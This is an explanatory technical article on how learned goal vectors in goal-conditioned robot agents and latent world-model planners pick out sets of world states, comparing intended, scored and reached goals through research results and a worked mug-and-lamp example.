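# Goals encoded as learned vectors, and how to tell which world states they denote

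## What a goal vector is and what it could denote

A goal-conditioned agent is a robot or program that receives its goal as an input, along with its observations of the world. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, usually trains an agent for one task, defined by a reward function that an engineer writes. A goal-conditioned agent can switch tasks when someone gives it a new goal, which may be specified as a target position, a photograph of the finished scene, a sentence or a reward function. Research on such agents goes back at least to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 paper *Learning to Achieve Goals* and now includes robot arms that work from a single picture.

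Raw images make poor goals because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different when compared pixel by pixel, as Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. Designers therefore pass the image through an encoder, a trained neural network that turns an image, a sentence or a state into a list of numbers. When an agent uses this list as its goal, the list is called a goal vector. The space of vectors that an encoder can produce is its latent space.

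The state is the full condition of the world at a moment, including where the mug is, how the arm is bent, and whether the lamp is on. The agent rarely has the state and instead receives an observation, such as a camera frame in which the arm may hide the mug. A policy is the function that picks the next action, and a goal-conditioned policy picks it using both the current observation and the goal. The scoring rule is the function the agent or its planner uses to measure how well a state matches the goal vector. It is often a distance between two vectors.

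In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is the vector and R_g is a function that measures progress towards the goal. They describe goals as constraints on states. A constraint can be as strict as one exact configuration or as loose as "find a red object or a wooden one", so in general a goal picks out a set of states.

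### From a goal image to a movement

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example with a real robot arm. It presents a family of latent world models from FAIR, an AI research group at Meta. These models predict how the encoded state changes under actions, so that a planner can compare the predicted outcomes with a goal vector.

To set a goal, the researchers run the arm through a predefined motion, place the object by hand where the gripper can hold it, and record an image of the finished scene. An encoder with fixed weights, V-JEPA 2.1, divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and assigns 1,664 numbers to each patch. Together, these numbers form the goal vector, z_g. For one camera view at 240 by 320 pixels, the smaller of the two image sizes used in training, z_g contains about half a million numbers.

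The arm then has to move. The planner considers many candidate sequences of actions. For each one the world model predicts the encoding of the scene some steps ahead, and the planner adds up the absolute differences between that prediction and z_g. It prefers the sequence with the smallest sum:

a* = argmin over a of ‖ẑ(a) − z_g‖₁

where ẑ(a) is the predicted encoding after the actions a. No other signal in this loop carries the task.

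*V-JEPA 2* (2025), the paper whose method RoboJEPA extends, describes this crude search on the same make of robot arm, a Franka. The planner draws a batch of random actions from bell curves, scores each one with the world model, recentres the curves on the best ones, and draws again. After ten rounds of 800 samples, it returns the mean of the curves. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, the camera takes a new frame, and the search restarts. Each action took about 16 seconds to compute on one graphics card.

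The largest RoboJEPA model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts when given one image of the final state. *V-JEPA 2* reports higher pick-and-place rates, 80% with a cup and 65% with a box, but its model was given three images in sequence, showing the object in the grip, near its destination and in place. The rates aren't directly comparable because the objects and laboratories differ. The people who chose the intermediate images for *V-JEPA 2* also did some of the planning.

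Other agents act without a search. Nair and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short vector from which a second network can rebuild it. They then trained a policy that took the encoded current image z and the encoded goal image z_g as inputs, with the reward −‖z − z_g‖, the negative distance between the two. When a physical Sawyer arm pushed a puck toward a target, the puck finished 4.5 cm away on average, against 14.9 cm for a baseline that worked on raw images. They measured those distances by hand over 15 trials because the system had no access to the puck's position. After training, the policy maps the two vectors to a movement without computing the distance between them, so whether that movement reduces the distance depends on how well training went.

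### The intended set, the scored set and the reached set

Suppose a person photographs a mug on a shelf and gives the picture to such an arm. The intended set contains the world states this person would accept. The mug must be on that part of the shelf, but its handle can probably be at any angle and the arm can probably be parked anywhere. The picture doesn't show which of its details matter. The scored set contains the states that the scoring rule counts as reaching the goal, or ranks best. The reached set contains the states the agent ends up in when it runs with that goal vector.

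For an encoder f, a goal vector z, a distance d and a tolerance ε, the scored set is

{ s : d(f(s), z) ≤ ε }

in words, all states s whose encoding lies within ε of the goal vector. The notation f(s) hides a step. The encoder receives an observation of s, so whatever the camera misses has already dropped out before the encoder runs. And somebody has to choose ε. RoboJEPA's planner has no such threshold. It only ranks outcomes, and for a planner of that kind the scored set consists of the states at the top of the ranking, with the cut-off left to whoever is asking. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, likewise treat a planner's target as an embedding that represents a set of states.

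Agents can miss the intended set for unrelated reasons, and RoboJEPA isolates one of them, poor prediction. All its models, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, share one frozen encoder and one scoring rule, so the scored set for a given goal picture is the same for every model and only the quality of the predictions changes. Models below 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident after a successful grasp and dropped the object, while the larger ones kept it closed. Success at lifting rose from 30% to 50% between the 4-billion and the 8-billion model, and all of that gain came from a change in the reached set.

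A success rate gives only limited evidence about which states score well. When the 8-billion-parameter model fails at pick-and-place, the arm may have stopped in a state that scores badly because the world model mispredicted, or in one that scores well even though the object is in the wrong place. The 27% figure is compatible with any mixture of these failures. A better predictor would help with the first kind but not the second, where the scoring rule rates the wrong states highly.

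*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the encoder and predictor fixed and changing the scoring rule. In its simplest test, TwoRoom, a dot must travel from one room to another through a doorway, and the picture depends only on the dot's position. The usual rule scores a predicted vector by its squared straight-line distance to the goal vector. Under this rule, with goals 75 steps away, the dot arrived in 27% of runs. In every failure it got stuck in one region far from the goal, and computing the score for every position in the rooms revealed pockets of good scores in such places.

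They then replaced the straight-line distance with the length of the shortest path through a network of neighbouring training examples, and success at the same range rose to 95%. The new rule kept its advantage when a perfect simulator replaced the learned predictor, so it was not merely compensating for bad predictions. The goal vector was the same under both rules, but different states ranked close to it. Which states a vector picks out therefore depends on both the encoder and the rule.

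Colas and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the achievement function and the policy both give a goal its meaning, and they compare the vector to a map. Their achievement function determines the scored set, and their policy produces the reached set. They have no equivalent of the intended set because they study agents that invent their own goals and have no person to satisfy.

### A mug, an arm and a lamp

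A small world that can be checked by hand makes the differences exact. Its state consists of a mug position m along a shelf, an arm position a along the same shelf, and a lamp that is on or off. The encoder outputs the pair (m, 3a), which leaves out the lamp. A person wants the mug at 4 and the lamp on, and does not care where the arm rests. The arm happens to be at 2 when they take the goal picture, so the goal vector is z = (4, 6). The scoring rule is straight-line distance with ε = 2.5.

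| Mug | Arm | Lamp | Encoder output | Distance to z | In the scored set? | In the intended set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | on | (4, 6) | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 | on | (2, 6) | 2 | yes | no |
| 4 | 3 | on | (4, 9) | 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | 2 | off | (4, 6) | 0 | yes | no |

The rule counts the task as finished when the mug is still at 2 and the arm is in the right place, but as unfinished when the mug is where it belongs and the arm is one unit off. No threshold fixes both errors, because ε must be at least 3 to accept the finished state and below 2 to reject the unfinished one.

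The scored set contains every state with (m − 4)² + 9(a − 2)² ≤ 6.25, regardless of the lamp's state. The mug can be up to 2.5 units from its target position, while the arm can be only about 0.8 units from its own. Someone who cares about the mug would want the tighter limit on the mug.

A scoring rule that compares only the first number of each vector and sets ε to 0.5 fixes the first two errors. The arm no longer matters, and the mug must lie within half a unit of 4. But no rule that uses only the vectors can distinguish states that differ only in the lamp, because their encodings are identical. This is a collision, which means that two inputs that differ in a way people care about receive the same or nearly the same vector. Changing the goal vector does not help either, because no vector in this latent space stands for "lamp on".

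The reached set also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the planner can bring about one of two outcomes within its horizon, the mug at 2 with the arm at 2, or the mug at 4 with the arm at 3. It picks the first and leaves the mug where it was. A planner with a longer horizon could move the mug, bring the arm back to 2 and reach distance 0. Seeing this correct result, the person might conclude that the vector meant "mug at 4" all along, although the scored set would be just as wrong as before.

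The tripled arm resembles a real problem. You et al. repeat an older finding that the distance between a camera frame and a goal image mostly reflects large objects such as the robot's arm, which is one reason designers moved to learned encodings. Zholus et al. also built a simulated pushing task in which the arm has the same pose at the start and in the goal image, so that only the object is out of place, much as in the second row of the table. No model succeeded with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations of training. They attribute this to the world model learning how the arm moves before it learns how objects respond to a push. A scoring rule that gives the object too little weight would also leave it in the same spot, and watching the arm would not show which fault was responsible.

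Knowing what a goal vector denotes means knowing which states fall in its scored set, and whether those states match the intended set and the reached set. In the mug world, a short inequality defines the scored set. RoboJEPA's encoder is a large video network and its goal vector has hundreds of thousands of entries, so a corresponding inequality exists in a sense, but nobody could tell from reading it which states satisfy it.

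### Form and meaning

Linguists distinguish an expression's syntax, which is how its parts combine, from its semantics, which is what it means. For example, an active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in syntax but report the same event. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) propose the same distinction for goals. For any way of writing down goals, they ask which rules govern its form and what the form represents.

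Their main example is reward. In reinforcement learning, a goal takes the form of numbers attached to experiences. On their account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards combine over time and possible outcomes into a value, typically the expected sum of rewards with later ones counting for less. Values then rank policies from better to worse, and they take the numbers to refer to this preference over policies.

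Different numbers can express the same goal. In decision theory, doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, leaves the underlying preferences unchanged. Adding rewards for progress, however, can change the best behaviour. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and also rewards each improvement on the previous day's time. If slipping back carries no penalty, the best strategy is to slip back and improve repeatedly. The extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it has the mathematical form of a difference of potentials, so that the runner loses by slipping back what was gained by improving.

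Conversely, a language of goals can lack an expression for something a person might want. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 result by Abel and other colleagues, who considered ways of sorting an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Some of these sortings cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the latest state.

Their table of goal languages runs from simple reward to temporal logic and reward-producing programs and has no entry for learned vectors, but the mug world shows how the distinction carries over:

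- If the encoder output (2m, 6a) and the tolerance were 5, the goal vector would be (8, 12) and the scored set would not change at all.
- If the encoder output the arm first and three times the mug second, the old vector (4, 6) would put the arm at 4 and the mug at 2.
- A goal about the lamp is one that this encoding cannot express.

Two differences remain. First, for Abel and Ho a goal's meaning is a preference over whole ways of behaving. A robot arm that carries a full mug over a laptop and one that goes around it may end in the same state, so a set of final states can't distinguish them. Second, an engineer chooses the rewards and the rule for adding them up, whereas training determines what each number in a learned goal vector responds to, without anyone choosing it.

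Philosophers have asked a more basic question, whether a machine's internal symbols can mean anything without a person to interpret them. The usual example is someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and only gets from one unknown symbol to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the question again for networks that compute with vectors. They argue that some language models do refer to the world, through the right causal and historical relations to it, and that access to images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If they are right, putting a camera on a robot does not by itself settle what its vectors refer to. Much of the practical question still makes sense either way, because the scored set and the reached set are determined by an encoder, a rule and a machine's behaviour, and only the intended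 set depends on a person.

### Inspecting and editing the goal

An explicit goal input appeals to people who want to oversee an agent's objective, because a goal vector sits in a known place where an operator can log it, compare it with yesterday's and replace it without retraining. When training has spread an objective through millions of weights, an observer must infer it from behaviour. RoboJEPA switches from grasping to lifting when it gets a different picture, with the same weights and planner settings. Some alignment researchers hope to do something similar with the goals that an agent forms internally, by finding and rewriting them. But each of these uses depends on reading the vector. In the mug world, a person can change (4, 6) to (1, 6) and work out that the arm will now tend to leave the mug near 1 and will still ignore the lamp. Someone who changes a few thousand of RoboJEPA's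 half a million numbers has altered the objective, but has no comparable way to work out which world states now satisfy it.

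## Choosing what the goal vector encodes

A designer who wants a readable goal can write it by hand. If a simulator reports the world as named quantities, such as a cube's position and rotation and the angle of each joint in a robot arm, the goal can be a list of wanted values, which anyone can check. But a complete list specifies more than the designer wants. Many agents learn by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent later reached as though it had been the goal. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, point out that copying the whole state into the goal makes the agent try to reproduce the arm's pose and the gripper's setting as well as the cube's position.

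Their remedy is a second list, q, of ones and zeros that marks which quantities count. Given a reference state g, the goal becomes the set

{ s′ : (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε }

where n is the number of ones in q. In words, it contains every state whose marked quantities lie close enough to the reference values. A person can read this scored set before the agent moves.

They tested the idea in OGBench, a suite of simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks in which agents learn from a fixed set of recordings. On the arm tasks, averaged over five learning algorithms, agents succeeded 24.5% of the time with full-state goals and 55.0% with marked goals. Agents trained with goals that held only the official task's quantities reached 60.6%, but they need retraining for every new kind of goal. With marked goals, a single trained agent could pursue the cube's position, its rotation or a gripper position,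 depending on q, although it had trouble matching position and rotation together.

### Goals from pictures

All of this needs the named list, but a robot with a camera has only pixels. Nair and colleagues wanted an agent that could take any picture as its goal. Their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals, uses the variational autoencoder and latent-distance reward from their puck-pushing result. Because the encoder accepts any camera image, nobody has to decide in advance how many objects a goal may include. In simulation, they trained an agent with two pucks always on the table, then tested it with none, one or two, and it did as well as before. A hand-written list would have needed a different length for each number of pucks.

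In simulated pushing, an agent whose reward was based on the straight-line distance between latent vectors learned faster than one whose reward was based on pixel-by-pixel error. A version that weighted each number in the vector by the encoder's certainty about it did much worse. The researchers suspect that tiny variances produced very large rewards.

The agent practises on randomly generated goals, so nobody has to set them. Training pushes image encodings towards a normal distribution, so the researchers can fit a normal distribution to them, draw a random vector from it and give that vector to the policy as a goal. They also reuse old experience by replacing the goal in half of the stored samples with a newly drawn vector and recomputing the reward. A real robot arm learned to reach visual targets from 10,000 samples, about an hour of movement, and to push a puck from about 25,000.

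The policy learns part of its behaviour from randomly drawn vectors, which have no intended set of world states because they do not come from a photograph or express anyone's wish. The researchers also keep retraining the encoder on images that the agent collects, so the same picture can later receive a different vector.

A single vector for a whole scene works less well when the scene contains several objects. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, argue that the encodings of different objects can overlap in such a vector. A reward based on distance to the whole vector also requires the agent to put every object in place at once, which strong learning algorithms struggled to do even with perfect descriptions of the objects. The paper's encoder outputs a separate vector for each object, with designated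 entries for position, size and depth and other entries for appearance, and the agent works through the objects one by one. A person can read the position entries because the researchers fixed their role in advance.

### What each training objective keeps

A designer rarely chooses the contents of a learned vector directly. The designer chooses a training objective, and the contents follow from it. (Encoders that take a reward function as input raise separate questions.)

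**Reconstruction.** A variational autoencoder learns by maximising

E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL( q(z | s) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image s from the vector z. The second is a penalty for making z differ from random noise, and β sets its weight. In the version that Nair and colleagues used, the decoder predicts each pixel separately, so the first term is a sum over pixels and depends most on things that change many of them. In a photograph of the mug, the arm covers a large area and the lamp alters the brightness of everything, so leaving either out of z lowers the first term a lot. The direction of the mug's handle affects only a few pixels, so encoding it may raise the first term by less than it adds to the penalty. The formula does not include the task or what the arm can move.

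**Temporal distance.** *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) represents a goal g as a function that takes any state s and returns d*(s, g), a measure of how long the agent would need to get from s to g. In a deterministic environment, d* is the number of steps on the shortest path. In general, d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g), where V* is the highest expected reward for an agent that earns 1 on reaching g, multiplied by γ for each step it takes.

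They prove that this function, f, holds enough information to act optimally. At state s, the policy picks the action with the highest expected γ^f(s′), where s′ is the next state. Because f(s′) is the distance d*(s′, g), γ^f(s′) equals V*(s′, g), so the policy is optimal, and it uses the goal only through f. The proof assumes a finite or countable set of states and actions, and the policy in it uses the true transition probabilities.

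Their other theorem concerns noise. It assumes that each observation comes from exactly one underlying state, and that the reward depends only on whether the agent's underlying state matches the goal's. Two pictures of the same underlying state then define identical rewards, so the best achievable value from every starting point is the same for both, and so are all the distances. The two pictures therefore get the same representation, even if they differ in other ways.

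A function over all states is too large to fit in a network, so Park and colleagues train two encoders, ψ for states and φ for goals, so that the product ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) approximates a transformed version of the distance. They then use φ(g), usually 256 numbers, as the goal vector. Across 13 OGBench tasks that supply the state as numbers, average success was 41% with these vectors, 34% with the raw goal and 35% with the best of four rival encodings. With a different learning algorithm, one rival matched them. On two button puzzles that the agent sees through a camera, every encoding scored 0%, while agents that received the raw goal image reached 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues think this is because those agents see the current and goal images stacked together and can compare them directly, whereas an encoder has to compress the goal before any comparison.

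**Choice of action.** The oldest of these ideas about control is to keep only what changes the agent's behaviour. In *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018) measured how differently a trained policy acts for two goals, averaged over many starting states. They then trained an encoder whose distances match those differences. In their illustration, houses A and B are close together, but a car must take different roads to reach them, so the encoder places them far apart. House C is on the same road as B, so the encoder places it near B.

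*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for this idea. It studies agents that split a long task between a high-level policy, which proposes the next subgoal as a vector, and a low-level policy, which moves the agent towards it. Designers usually take the vector from a network trained to estimate value, meaning how near the agent is to its goal. Such a vector can leave the agent unable to choose an action. For example, if an agent is at s on a number line, the goals s + 1 and s − 1 are both one step away. A vector that holds only the distance equals 1 for both goals, so it gives the value exactly but doesn't show the agent which way to step.

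The full function that Park and colleagues define avoids this problem because it includes distances from the neighbouring states. For example, the goal s + 1 is 0 steps from s + 1 and 2 steps from s − 1. A short learned vector that estimates value only for the current state may lose that difference.

Writing S for the state, G for the goal, A for the best action and Z for the goal vector, a vector is action-sufficient if

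I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

The left side is a mutual information that measures how much someone who already knows the state and the vector would still learn about the best action from the true goal. Hyeon and colleagues show that a policy's expected error is the sum of this quantity and a modelling error. Further training of the policy can shrink the modelling error, but it can't restore information that the vector has lost. To limit that loss, they train the encoder together with the low-level policy to predict good actions. They prove that, if the data reflect optimal behaviour, the lost information is then no larger than the gap between the training loss and its lowest possible value.

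In OGBench they compared encodings on the job of arranging several cubes, with the rest of the agent unchanged:

| Encoding of the subgoal | Success, two cubes | Success, three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw subgoal) | 27% | 23% |
| Autoencoder | 35% | 24% |
| Trained to estimate value | 26% | 16% |
| Trained to predict actions | 42% | 41% |

A poor value estimate does not explain the weak third row. When a planner that supplied perfect subgoals replaced the high-level policy, the value-based encoding still scored only 1% against 28% with four cubes, and 5% against 53% on a cube task seen through a camera, although the value network ranked states along the route correctly. Splitting the task did not always help. An agent with a single policy and no goal encoder did better than all of these on two cubes, at 69%, though not on three.

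### What the policy needs and what a reader needs

Hyeon and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's middling scores to the detail it keeps. Its vector must hold enough information to reconstruct the goal exactly, including information irrelevant to the next movement, and the high-level policy has to predict all of it. But some of that detail helps a person understand the agent's goal. Unlike the action-based encoder, the autoencoder also comes with a decoder, which turns its vectors back into pictures.

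A goal vector can be sufficient for choosing actions and still reveal little about the goal. The clearest example is a small test world, a 4 by 4 grid with an agent and two cubes, in which Hyeon and colleagues could compute every quantity exactly. One of their encodings keeps only the direction of each remaining displacement, such as "left and up", and drops the distance. Agents with this encoding tended to succeed. But if a cube is in the bottom right corner and the vector encodes "left and up" for it, a reader can tell only that its destination is one of nine squares. The agent still gets the cube to the right square because the encoder compares the state with the true goal again after every move, so no single vector has to specify the destination.

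The noise theorem of Park and colleagues has a similar drawback. Suppose other people switch the lamp beside the shelf on and off, and the modeller treats this as noise because the arm can't reach the switch. The theorem then guarantees that two goal pictures that differ only in the lamp get the same representation. This helps with control, but it means the goal vector can't encode a person's wish to have the lamp on. The theorem takes the division between state and noise as given, so somebody has to choose it, and the person who later sets the goal might have chosen differently.

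Some encoders also prevent operators from checking whether a goal has changed simply by comparing today's goal vector with yesterday's. These encoders take the current state as well as the goal, so an unchanged goal yields a new vector at every step. Hyeon and colleagues use such an encoder, and Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, add one to the vectors of Park and colleagues. They argue that a fixed vector can't indicate which part of the goal still needs work. Their version raised success on nearly every navigation task with numerical input, but on arm tasks and puzzles it matched or fell below the original method of Park and colleagues. When the vector changes, an operator can't tell whether the goal changed or the robot moved unless the log also holds the state and the original goal.

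A goal can leave out detail and still be readable. The ones and zeros that Vélez García and colleagues use also leave out detail, but a reader can see exactly which quantities the goal ignores. With a learned encoder, somebody has to find that out by experiment.

### Scrambled goal vectors in mazes

An agent that reliably reaches its goals does not necessarily have a goal vector that describes them accurately. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested how far success depends on the information in the vector. Because the exact number of steps between any two cells of a deterministic maze can be computed, they could replace the learned vectors of Park and colleagues with exact distances, in most mazes from 256 landmark states, and leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

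Using exact distances instead of learned vectors hardly helped. Of nine comparisons, across several mazes, simulated robots and two learning algorithms, six showed no reliable difference. Exact distances did better in two, by 6.4 and 19.5 percentage points, and learned vectors did better in the other, by 8.2.

The researchers then added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances, either to all of them or only to the farthest quarter. With a four-legged robot in a large maze, none of the sixteen settings changed average success by more than 7.6 points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. When the far distances had the most noise, the vectors ranked distant goals in roughly reverse order. Finally, the researchers replaced the distances with a different list of random numbers for each maze cell. Under one of the two algorithms, success was 31.9% with the random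 code, 30.0% with exact distances and 32.2% with the learned vectors.

By contrast, attaching random numbers to the robot's own position more than doubled success. A simpler method that needs no map, adding sine and cosine values computed from the robot's coordinates, also more than doubled it, from 32.2% to 83.9% with the learned goal vectors. With these values added, the learned vectors still beat raw goal coordinates by 12.9 points. But Park and colleagues had reported 28% for their vectors and 16% for the raw goal on this maze, and a gain of that size evidently does not require correct distances.

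The random code identifies its cell, and a table of cells and codes would translate it perfectly. But because the codes are assigned at random, those of neighbouring cells are no more alike than those of cells at opposite ends of the maze, and a vector halfway between two codes doesn't represent any particular place. The robot would succeed about as often with the random code as with the exact distances. Its success rate is evidence that the policy can tell goals apart, but poor evidence that similar vectors mean similar goals. People rely on that similarity when they interpret a vector by looking at its nearest neighbours, or adjust a goal by slightly changing a few numbers.

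The finding has limits. Sakib and colleagues tested only navigation in which the agent receives its state as numbers, and they ran the full range of corruptions on only one maze. Several of their confidence intervals are wider than the five-point tolerance they had set, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their learners also took the training signal from the recorded states and used the goal vector only as an input. In contrast, Nair and colleagues' system uses the distance to the goal vector as the reward, and RoboJEPA's planner ranks plans by such a distance, so a random code would give neither system any guidance. On the cube tasks, the choice of encoding made a large difference, with scores of 16% and 41% on three cubes. The better score shows that the vector keeps what the next action depends on, but it doesn't show that a person could read the vector.

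Policies may also learn to depend on the goal vector less than their success suggests. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on goals at various distances, then tested them on nearby subgoals from a perfect planner, so the test was equally hard for each. Policies that imitate recorded actions became much worse at reaching these subgoals when their training goals had been far away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less. For both kinds, longer training distances made the action depend less on the goal and more on the current state, as measured by how much the action changes when either input changes slightly.

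A distant goal gives little information about the next move. If a recording shows someone putting three objects in place, up to six orders could have led to the same final scene, so that scene doesn't show which object came first. Training on such goals therefore does little to make a policy use them. This may partly explain the maze results, and it means that a policy can succeed fairly often even when the goal vector affects its actions only weakly.

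### Why a single number need not mean anything

Even if an encoder captures the state of the world completely, each number in the vector might not stand for one thing, such as the first for the mug and the second for the arm. Identifiability theory studies when training guarantees such a correspondence, and most of its results show that an objective determines a representation only up to some transformation.

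In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) consider a world with independent, normally distributed hidden variables z, which an unknown process turns into images. LeJEPA, a training method from the same family as the V-JEPA encoders, pulls the vectors of successive views together while keeping the overall distribution of vectors standard normal. They prove that if training reaches its optimum, the encoder outputs Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Any nonlinearity in the encoding would make successive vectors match less closely, because successive values of a hidden variable have some correlation ρ below 1, while a squared term correlates by only ρ², a cubic term by ρ³, and so on. Within the class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are normally distributed.

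Training can't remove the rotation, because a round bell curve looks the same from every direction and so the objective gives every rotation the same score. If an encoder outputs the positions of a mug and an arm as (m, a), rotating that output by 45 degrees gives ((m + a)/√2, (a − m)/√2). With the mug at 4 and the arm at 2, the vector becomes roughly (4.24, −1.41). Straight-line distances between vectors stay the same, but someone who adds 1 to the first number to move the mug now asks for the mug and the arm each to move by about 0.7.

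We can't detect the mixture from successful planning either. Klindt and colleagues prove that if rotation doesn't change the planner's costs, planning with the rotated vectors gives exactly the same actions as planning with the true variables. RoboJEPA's sum of absolute differences doesn't meet this condition, because rotation changes it. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) describes a similar result for world models that include actions, which again recovers the hidden variables only up to rotations and reflections. Klindt and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the vector has as many numbers as the world has hidden variables, which is very unlikely for an encoder that assigns 1,664 numbers to every image patch.

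Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, separate the variables by adding the condition that no two hidden variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. In their example, a household robot must slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If one number mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. Such a mixture affects everything that either position affects, so they search all rotations for the one in which the observations depend on the fewest numbers. They prove that this rotation recovers every hidden variable up to order and sign, provided that the original representation was already correct up to rotation and that the effects don't happen to cancel.

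The condition is weaker than those in earlier work, but an ordinary camera view could violate it. If the cup and the knife can each be anywhere on the table, both affect the same pixels across all possible scenes. Even when the condition holds, the theorem doesn't determine the order or signs of the numbers, so somebody still has to move the cup and see which number changes and in which direction.

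## Working out which states the agent scores as reaching the goal

Sliding a cup and measuring how the score changes shows which positions the agent will count as reaching the goal, while measuring which numbers in the vector change shows how the vector is organised. Measuring the score works best for planners that compare an imagined final vector with the encoded goal picture, because anyone who has the encoder can compute that comparison for any image.

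Most of the evidence comes from one such planner. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small latent world model on camera images and recorded actions. Other groups have since analyzed its released weights. The model's encoder turns each image into a vector of 192 numbers.

### The cost and the search

LeWorldModel judges a sequence of actions, a, by the cost

C(a) = ‖ẑ_H(a) − z_g‖²

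Here z_g is the encoded goal picture and ẑ_H(a) is the vector that the model predicts after H blocks of actions. The formula subtracts one vector from the other, squares the 192 differences and adds them up. To find actions with a low cost, the planner uses the cross-entropy method, the same kind of search as in *V-JEPA 2*. In each of 30 rounds, it draws 300 candidate sequences from bell curves, then refits the curves to the 30 candidates with the lowest cost. For each candidate, the model predicts the vector after the first block of actions, and the planner feeds that prediction back in with the next block until the sequence ends. In the usual settings, a plan has five blocks of five actions, and the planner carries out all 25 before it searches again.

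Only the order of the costs matters, as with RoboJEPA's planner. A person can find out which states the planner scores as reaching the goal by comparing that order with how they would rank the states.

### Changing one thing at a time

To study the scored set alone, a person can leave the predictor out, put the world into a state s, take a picture and compute ‖f(s) − z_g‖² directly. The test then goes like this:

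1. List the factors of the scene, such as the object's position and rotation, the arm's pose and the lighting. Include the ones that should make no difference.
2. Start from the goal scene, change one factor by a small amount, hold everything else fixed, and record the cost. Repeat with larger changes.
3. Express each change in a unit that allows comparison, such as the largest error that still counts as success.
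4. Collect pairs of states in which a person can say which is better, and count how often the better state has the lower cost. A share of 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.
5. Repeat the count for states close to the goal and for states far from it.

In the mug world, the encoder outputs (m, 3a) and the goal vector is (4, 6). From m = 4, a = 2, moving the mug by one unit raises the squared distance by 1, moving the arm by one unit raises it by 9, and switching the lamp changes nothing. These three measurements are enough to show, without seeing the encoder, that the lamp does not count and that the planner scores an arm one unit off the same as a mug three units off.

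Leaving the predictor out can show whether the encoder and the rule themselves misjudge states. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs of LeWorldModel on a task where a simulated arm moves a cube. They restored the simulator to the moment of a bad decision and carried out another plan that the search had considered. The planner's choice left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while the alternative left it 1.49 cm away, which counts as success. But when they encoded pictures of the two actual outcomes, the failure had a cost of 207 and the success a cost of 345, so the encoder and the rule together scored the failure as closer to the goal.

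In another failed run, the encoded outcomes were in the right order, with a cost of 227 for the failure and 81 for the success. The predicted vectors reversed that order, with a cost of 2.87 for the failure and 55.00 for the success. A better predictor could have saved this run, but it would not have helped the run with the 10 cm miss.

Zeng and colleagues also show why the list should include factors that ought not to matter. In a third run, they changed only the appearance of the scene, and the robot failed. When they restored the original appearance for just the first planning step, it succeeded.

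Testing every state is possible only in tiny worlds. In TwoRoom, You and colleagues mapped the cost by placing the dot at every allowed position on a grid with four-pixel spacing. A robot arm with several joints and a movable object has far too many states for this, so most researchers vary one factor or sample pairs.

### The hand and the object

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran the one-factor test on JEPA-WM's planner, using Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. This is a different paper from the maze study with scrambled goal vectors. JEPA-WM is another latent world model, and it compares images using DINOv2, a vision network with fixed weights.

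In each of nine tasks that involve an object, they placed the arm and the object independently in 30 arrangements. They measured how much the agent's score worsened from moving only the hand by 5 cm, and from leaving only the object off its target by the largest error that still counts as success. Moving the hand worsened the score 2.6 to 14 times as much as misplacing the object, depending on the task.

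Take the mildest ratio, 2.6, and two ways in which a run could end:

- In the first end state, the hand matches the goal picture and the object lies at the very edge of its tolerance. Call its cost 1.
- In the second, the object is exactly where it should be and the hand is 5 cm away from its position in the picture. Its cost is 2.6.

The planner picks the first end state. Most people would pick the second, because they wanted the object moved and didn't care about the hand. The planner would also pick some failures over the finished task. If the cost grows with the square of the object's error, the object could be about 1.6 times its tolerance from the target before the two costs became equal. With a ratio of 14, it could be 3.7 times its tolerance away.

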